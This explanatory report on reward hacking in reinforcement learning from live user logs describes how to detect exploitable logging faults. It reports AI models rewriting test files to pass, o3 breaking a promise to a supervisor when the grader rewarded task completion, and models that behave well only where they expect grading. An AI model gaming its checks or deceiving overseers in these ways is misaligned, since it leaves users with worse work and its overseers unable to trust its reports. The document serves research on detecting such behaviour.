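Neither high reward nor behaviour that looks like deception shows that an optimizer intended to exploit a fault. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of digital organisms, short computer programs under selection, from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then randomised the inputs, and some organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test by luck.

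A model's written reasoning is better evidence, but incomplete. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on information about the grader without writing it down, and that its reasoning often doesn't neatly match its final action. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because models sometimes recognise the statement as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want.

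The method is to change what a model believes and observe whether its behaviour follows. Two copies of the model each train on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse the two. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

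Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of o3 from early to late in its training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preference gained influence over the model during training relative to the preferences of each of the three other parties, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

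In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish the job. After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

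A habit learned from past rewards would not produce this difference, because both copies had the same past rewards and differed only in the documents they were trained on. However, the evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so if the method finds no effect in a new model, that model may not have learned the documents' content. They did not test whether a model had learned about a real fault in its reward.

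The same approach could be used on a suspected logging fault. At the help desk, the two explanations for why the assistant sends so many links lead to different predictions:

| Test | If links are a habit that training selected | If the assistant acts on what it believes about the log |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the model from before training on the log | It already sends links sometimes | It may or may not send them |
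| Repair the double counting without announcing it | Links fade as training continues | Links fade as training continues, or sooner if the assistant learns of the repair |
| Train copies on documents stating that reloads no longer count twice | No immediate change | Links become rarer at once |
| Train copies on documents describing a different fault, which the assistant has never triggered | No immediate change | The assistant starts to trigger the new fault |

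The last two tests are the informative ones because they change the assistant's information but not its reward history. Each test needs a second version with the opposite documents, because reading a lot about links might itself make an assistant send more or fewer of them.

### From one exploit to broader misconduct

A narrow exploit may develop into a broader habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both learned to change the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models, using a choice between two neutral styles of code. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose over this training from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents had not mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b,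 at least, seems to have acquired a general tendency to follow the grader.

In Anthropic's 2025 work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that teaching models to reward hack also made them misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues, summarising the result, explain that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate aim from completing the task. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable partly helps by narrowing the gap between what the designers appear to want and what they reward, but models trained this way can still generalise badly.

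It is uncertain whether ordinary logging faults lead to wider misconduct. A model that rewrites a test file is doing something its training data describes as cheating. Zhang's models passed weak tests with programs that looked like honest attempts, and Zhang notes that such errors lack the "cheating semantics" that produce the broader misconduct, though the experiment did not test this. Sending a link that makes a page reload is also ordinary behaviour for a support assistant. The risk of wider misconduct is probably low when nothing marks the behaviour as a trick. It may be higher for behaviour like Composer's broken calls, which are plainly not attempts at the task, and higher still if the model's own reasoning describes the fault.

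### Whether the repair depends on the answer

Once designers have found a fault, the first repair is the same whether a policy exploits it from a habit that training selected or because it seeks reward. If exploiting the fault no longer increases reward, the habit loses its advantage and the reward-seeking policy has no reason to continue. Cursor began to count broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits, and neither step required knowing what Composer intended. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed its physics.

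Selection can reinforce a trigger only after the policy has happened to produce it, but a model that reasons about its reward can exploit a fault without first triggering it by chance. If the help desk's assistant could search the company's internal documents and found a page explaining that reloads count twice, it might send links for that reason on the first day. Access to the logging code and its documentation therefore matters for such a model, but not for a script that copies templates.

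Intent also affects how far designers can trust their tests. A selected habit appears whenever its trigger does, so a test that reproduces ordinary working conditions should reveal it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which follows its grader may do well on tests of good behaviour because it predicts that such behaviour will be rewarded there, and may act differently where it predicts no grading. More varied training examples, the usual cure for a narrow habit, may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward on those examples too.

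Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about training on live use. They argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. This holds whether the hack comes from habit or intention, but only when the users' displeasure reaches people who can act on it. With the broken calls, the pipeline had been discarding the examples that would have revealed the bug.

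## Why these faults go unnoticed and which checks reveal them

Companies usually set alerts for metrics that fall, but an exploitable fault makes the metric rise. When the invented help desk's assistant moved from written steps to links, its logged resolution rate rose while it solved fewer problems, so an alert for a falling resolution rate would not have fired. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The fall was visible because Verma trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, whereas a company that has only its log would have seen only the reward rise.

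Auditing the log before training isn't enough to catch these faults, because the policy's behaviour changes during training. Suppose the company checks 500 tickets by hand while the assistant sends links in 1% of its replies. The sample would contain about five link tickets, and a fault that logs 30% of unsolved link tickets as resolved would produce less than one false resolution on average. Once the assistant sends only links, the same audit would find about 75 false resolutions.

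Two faults with the same error rate can also lead to different results. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checkers that accept the right answer and certain wrong ones. It holds the share of false positives fixed and varies how many questions the same wrong answer is accepted on. Accepting the same wrong answer on more questions suppresses exploitation in some conditions and amplifies it in others. Anyone auditing a log should therefore also check how many kinds of ticket one trigger would work on.

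Engineers can learn little from other companies' mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues remarked on the lack of published failures years ago, and Verma still describes the public record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Cursor's post is unusual because it admits two mistakes in a live training system, but it does not say how long either lasted or how the team discovered the broken tool calls.

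Data problems in machine learning often cause visible harm only after a delay. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) use the term *data cascades* for data problems that compound and cause harm downstream. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners, 92% of whom had experienced at least one. The study covered high-stakes uses such as health and did not examine policies that retrain on their own logs.

### Validating the data

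*Data validation* compares each new batch of data with a description of what it should look like. Breck and colleagues proposed such a method for Google's machine-learning pipelines in 2019. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes one tool, TensorFlow Data Validation, which builds a schema, a summary of each field's statistics, from earlier data. The tool alerts someone when a new batch departs from the schema, and that person decides whether to fix the data or change the schema.

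At the help desk, a schema check would catch a "resolved" field that suddenly contained text or was often empty, but not a false 1, because 1 is a legal value. The tool might flag that the share of replies with links had risen from 1% to 40%, but training changes the replies by design, so an engineer would probably approve the new schema. If the fault already existed when the tool built the schema, the schema would describe the faulty data as normal.

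*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes a validation system at Meta, reports that most machine-learning pipelines have some schema checks but still suffer many corruption problems. It calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. Most validation methods also raise alerts for expected changes, such as the jump in clicks on Black Friday. Engineers who receive many false alerts may start to ignore them, including the rare one that matters.

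### The sample-ratio test

When an A/B test assigns users at random, the group sizes should be close to the planned split. A *sample ratio mismatch* is a difference from that split too large to attribute to chance. Suppose a company splits 100,000 users evenly and its log shows 50,600 in one group and 49,400 in the other. The standard deviation of each group's size is √(100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 158, so the larger group is about 3.8 standard deviations above its expected size of 50,000. A gap at least that large occurs by chance in about one in 7,000 tests. The same proportions among 1,000 users (506 and 494) would be unremarkable, so the check must account for the number of users as well as the ratio.

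Microsoft runs this test on every experiment before anyone sees the results and treats a probability below 0.0005 as a failure. About 6% of its experiments fail the test. Investigators then look for the browser, country or other segment where the mismatch is strongest.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to such mismatches, gives a real example. The log showed 9,463 visitors for the old page and 7,681 for the new one, although traffic was split evenly. The new page appeared to convert slightly better, at 2.51% against 2.48%, but it took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with the tracking. If the 1,782 missing visitors all left without buying, the new page's rate was 2.04%, about 18% lower than the old page's; if they all bought, the rate was 21%. According to the guide, such bounds are often too wide to support a conclusion.

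The test can miss small losses. If a fault removes 1% of one group, a company needs nearly half a million users to detect it at Microsoft's threshold. The test also counts only users, so a user whose outcome is missing still counts as present. Similarly, counting tickets at the help desk would not reveal a lost "Solved" press that the system scores as 0, because the number of tickets stays the same.

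The third weakness matters most for training. A learning policy keeps changing how often it takes each action, so the expected split depends on the policy and on the data it has seen. The guide says that basic summary statistics are not enough in this case. A similar test is still possible if the log holds the probability of each chosen action. Suppose the assistant sends a link with probability 0.3 on each of 10,000 tickets, and a fault drops 30% of the tickets with links from the log. The log then holds 9,100 tickets, 2,100 of them with links. Dividing 2,100 by 0.3 should give roughly 9,100, but it gives 7,000, which is about 14 standard errors too low.

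A mismatch can also affect a single metric. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN test in which links opened in a new tab and the home page seemed to load 8.32% more slowly. In the old version, readers had returned with the back button, which reloaded the page quickly from the browser's memory. The new version lost those fast loads, so the average load time rose. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a ratio's numerator and denominator separately. For Composer, this would have shown the number of edits falling while the share that users kept rose.

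### A/A tests and exact replay

An A/A test gives both groups the same version, so their sizes should match the plan and their metrics should not differ significantly. Microsoft's *Data Quality* recommends it as an end-to-end test of an experiment system. It can find faults in how the system assigns users. *Taxonomy Of Causes* describes one such fault, a bug that gave one group 499 of 1,000 buckets of users instead of 500, which turned a 50/50 split into 49.9/50.

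However, an A/A test can't reveal a fault that depends on the action, because both groups receive the same action. If both get links, the reload causes some resolutions to be logged twice in each group, and the two rates match. A more useful test changes only the suspected trigger. Half of the customers could receive a link that opens in a new tab, so the chat page never reloads. Both groups would get the same help article, so a large difference in logged resolutions would suggest a logging fault.

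Engineers can check the learning software by replaying a training run exactly. Agarwal and colleagues made every training run in the Decision Service repeatable. The system derives each random choice from the decision's key, records which version of the policy made it, and stores the order in which the learner processed events. Engineers can then rerun the training offline and look for the first point where it differs from the live run. In several cases this was enough to diagnose the failure, such as missing data. If the two runs match, engineers can rule out much of the system as the source of the fault.

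Replay starts from recorded events, so it repeats any fault that occurred before recording. For example, if a reload logged a "resolved" event twice, the event would appear twice in both runs.

### Counting events along the path

Microsoft's checklist for experiment data covers missing values, invalid values, the share of records that join successfully, duplicates and delays. It also recommends calculating these for each segment, because a large fault in one segment may hardly change the total. For a policy in training, the most important segments are the actions. If the help desk counted "resolved" events per solved ticket, it would find 1.3 for links and 1.0 for written steps. As long as links were 1% of replies, the overall average would be below 1.01.

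Lost events are harder to count because they leave no record. The sender can number its messages to help detect losses. DomainTools' *Farsight's Network Message* describes a format in which each container of data carries a sequence number, so that the receiver can track losses. If a server receives events 1, 2 and 4 from a customer's browser, event 3 is missing. But numbering doesn't reveal the loss of the last events, such as those that a closing page fails to send. It also can't reveal a press that never happened because the page had already closed.

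A company can track a record once it has entered the pipeline. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, gives each payload of data a unique identifier and records when it enters and leaves each segment of the pipeline. If the number of payloads entering a segment differs from the number leaving it, that segment has lost data. Retries don't distort the counts because a retried payload keeps its identifier.

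Wikimedia planned in 2025 to add counters of expected events to its experiment software and compare them with the events received, but did not settle how much loss is acceptable. Gupchup, Hosseinkashi and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (2018) that eliminating loss is impractical and that even its absolute level is hard to measure. A training team often doesn't need the absolute level, because it mainly needs to know whether loss differs between replies.

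### Comparing the log with something else

A second record of the same events can reveal a fault that isn't visible in the first. Mozilla compared event counts from an old and a new pipeline and found signs that about 40% of events had disappeared when it resent past data to an analytics service.

The help desk can check its log against its login server. Suppose, as before, that 90% of customers with a solved problem log in the next day and 20% of the others do. If the log misses 30% of the successes of written steps, then 58 of every 100 tickets answered with steps appear unsolved, but 18 of those were solved. About 42% of these 58 customers will log in the next day. The log records outcomes for links correctly, so only 20% of customers whose link tickets appear unsolved will log in. The difference shows that the log is missing successes after written steps. This check works only for problems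 that leave a trace in another system.

The most general check is to measure the true outcome on randomly chosen tickets, for example by telephone. If the logged rate for links is 65% and the true rate is 50%, following up 200 link tickets by phone would give an estimate with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 15-point gap would be more than four standard errors. Detecting a 2-point error with the same confidence would take about 11,000 calls. Rare kinds of reply will hardly appear unless the company samples each kind separately. Small samples can also give unreliable rankings, as in one of Verma's evaluations, where a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500.

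Customers who answer the telephone may differ from those who don't, so whether a reward is missing may again depend on its value. The measure also has to stay out of the training reward, or the assistant may learn to influence the calls, for instance by telling customers what to answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for automatic checkers. It takes the criteria that a model has just learned to satisfy and calculates the share that a stronger panel of judges rejects. With a training judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the panel rejected 15–21% of newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. Even a good judge gave undeserved credit throughout training. A rising share would be the warning sign, because it would mean that a larger part of each improvement was false.

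A company can also look for faults before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the reward checker by fuzzing, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to find defects, such as accepting a program's printed output as proof that the code is correct. At the help desk, employees could pose as customers and create tickets with known outcomes. One might reload the page after pressing "Solved", and another might reopen a ticket at 16:10 in Los Angeles. This would find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

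### Twyman's law

Twyman's law holds that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies it to a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised conversions by 337%. Three of 82 visitors had converted on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had been involved in tens of thousands of tests and had never seen a gain near that size. They calculate that even if a high proportion of tested ideas succeed, the result had a 63% chance of being false.

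The law helps only when a person sees the number and finds it surprising. A training loop could imitate this by stopping for review whenever the reward rises much faster than usual. This check would catch a fault that raises the reward sharply all at once, but it would miss a rise from 60% to 65% spread over thirty updates, because each step would be smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation.

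### The help desk's faults, check by check

Several of these checks would have passed while a fault was misleading the assistant.

| Fault | Checks that would pass | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The log drops 30% of link tickets | A/A test, validation of field values | Sample-ratio test using the logged probabilities |
| A restart closes the page before the customer can press "Solved" | Sample-ratio test, sequence numbers | Login records of customers whose tickets appear unsolved |
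| A page reload logs "resolved" twice | Sample-ratio test, A/A test, replay | "Resolved" events per ticket, for each kind of reply |
| A change of date in UTC hides afternoon reopenings | Sample-ratio test, counts of lost events | Resolution rate by hour, which is 80% for temporary links from 13:00 to 16:00 and 40% otherwise |
| A one-day join window cuts off slow successes | Sample-ratio test, sequence numbers | Share of successes that arrive late, which is 37% for steps and under 1% for links |
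| The email queue counts silence as success | Every check on the events themselves | Telephone calls to customers |

The last fault is the hardest to find, because only information from outside the log shows that half of the customers with unsolved problems gave up.

### Whether users expose the exploits

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to sustain, because users turn each attempt into a bug report. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no evidence from outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong.

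Cursor's experience partly supports their argument. A broken tool call stops the agent from doing its job, so users are likely to notice it, and Cursor did fix that fault. Users also report problems unprompted. In the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (April 2026), a user complained about the model's uneven quality. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the trouble in that session came from a bug involving non-English characters. They also denied that Composer 2 was retrained every five hours and said that the model stayed the same from day to day. The complaint therefore led to a real bug, but nothing in the thread indicates that live training caused it.

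As the post states, the argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, and it doesn't when a logging fault is exploitable. Users would also have to notice the harm as something new. When the assistant switches from steps to links, the number of customers with unsolved problems rises from 40 to 50 in every 100. Each of them sees an answer that did not work, as many customers did before. They can't know that a different reply would have done better on average, and nobody outside the company can see a double count.

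Users' reactions must also reach the engineers by a route that the fault does not affect. In the email queue, the log counts customers as satisfied when they silently give up. The team noticed Composer's excessive questions through monitoring, which engineers had to build.

Cursor's benchmark tests before each release can catch a model that has become worse at coding, but they would miss a behavior that exploits only the live reward and barely lowers benchmark scores.

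The balance may change as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback on long background tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. Users would then file fewer bug reports, but each would be better evidence of the true outcome.

### Telling an exploit from an improvement using logs alone

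Checking true outcomes takes a lot of resources, so it would help if the log could show whether a new policy is exploiting the reward or has really improved. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post, tests this with a small language model that plays Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The flawed reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score was higher when the model found the word faster.

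The experimenter first tried to produce an exploiting policy by reinforcement learning, and failed seven times. In the early attempts, exploiting the reward earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than playing well. After a later change to the reward raised this advantage to about 1.2, the model began to prolong its games partway through training, but it had stopped by the end. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made no difference.

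The experimenter therefore trained the model to copy a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. One resulting policy solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. Its true score nevertheless fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it solved them later. A company that tracked only the share of games solved would have adopted this policy.

To test the log, the experimenter had an honest policy play 2,000 games, choosing a random word 15% of the time. The experimenter then estimated each new policy's reward by reweighting these games by the ratio of new to old probabilities. If the new policy plays very differently, a few games receive nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* measures the share of games that still contribute meaningfully to the estimate. The experimenter decided beforehand to distrust any estimate with an effective sample size below 0.05.

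| New policy | Effective sample size | Share of moves the old policy would almost never choose |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different, equally good | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Three exploiting policies | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

All three exploiting policies fell below the effective sample size limit, but so did the much better player. A low value showed that a policy had moved far from the old one, but not why.

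For a fairer comparison, the experimenter adjusted an honest policy until its weights varied about as much as those of the exploiting policy that solved the most games. The experimenter then tested whether six diagnostics computed from the log tracked the gap between the flawed reward and the true score more closely than they tracked the distance between policies. All six failed. Effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44, below the required 0.50.

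The last column of the table looks more promising, since the exploiting policies made more moves that the old policy would almost never choose. The post treats this only as a candidate signal, because it would miss an exploit made of ordinary moves, and the experimenter did not build an exploit of that kind. The help desk's links are an example, since the assistant already sent them before training. The experiment is also small, with one model of half a billion parameters, 156 possible words and one random seed. Every exploiting policy learned from a script and targeted the same flaw.

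The log was still useful for rejecting bad candidates. The policy that was worse on both scores had an estimated reward of 0.365 from the log, close to the 0.355 measured in real games. A company could have discarded that policy without showing it to users. To find out whether a policy with a higher reward was exploiting the reward, the experimenter had to measure the true score directly.

Measurements of the true score can also mislead. One policy was first classified as exploiting because its true score appeared to fall by 0.051. Two repetitions with a more precise test gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, so the experimenter withdrew the classification and attributed the first result to noise.

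### Repairing the reward or returning to an earlier model

After finding a fault, engineers can correct the reward and continue training, or return to a model saved before the fault took effect. Cursor's post describes changing the rewards but doesn't mention returning to an earlier model.

Continuing to train on the corrected log works if the exploit lowers true reward. In the help desk's corrected log, written steps earn 0.60 and links 0.50, so training moves back towards written steps. In the replicator model with a step size of 1, going from 99.9% links back to 50% takes about 69 training steps, half as many as the climb from 0.1% to 50% took, when links had an advantage of 0.05. A policy that learns by plain gradient steps would again be much slower.

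A trigger that carries no penalty, like the advice to confirm from a computer, gets no such correction and may survive the repair. A broader tendency to follow the grader, which Højmark and colleagues measured in one model, may also survive, because correcting one reward would not obviously undo it. In these cases, it is safer to start from an earlier model.

Restoring a model to its state before a fault requires a saved model, the date the fault began and the original events. The Decision Service has the basic machinery, which Agarwal and colleagues built for crash recovery. Its learner loads the last saved model and reprocesses the events that have arrived since. However, its message queues keep events for up to seven days, which is far too short for a fault like Facebook's wrong video average, which lasted more than two years.

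If a fault arose after the events were recorded, for example in deduplication, the join or the metric definition, engineers can correct the code and recalculate the rewards from the stored events. But if an event never reached the log, they can at best estimate its value.

The events logged after the model was saved also come from a policy that the fault had already changed. Once the assistant sent almost only links, its log contained little information about written steps. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another policy's data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A team that goes back to the saved model would therefore do better to deploy it and collect new data, so customers would get the older model until training catches up.
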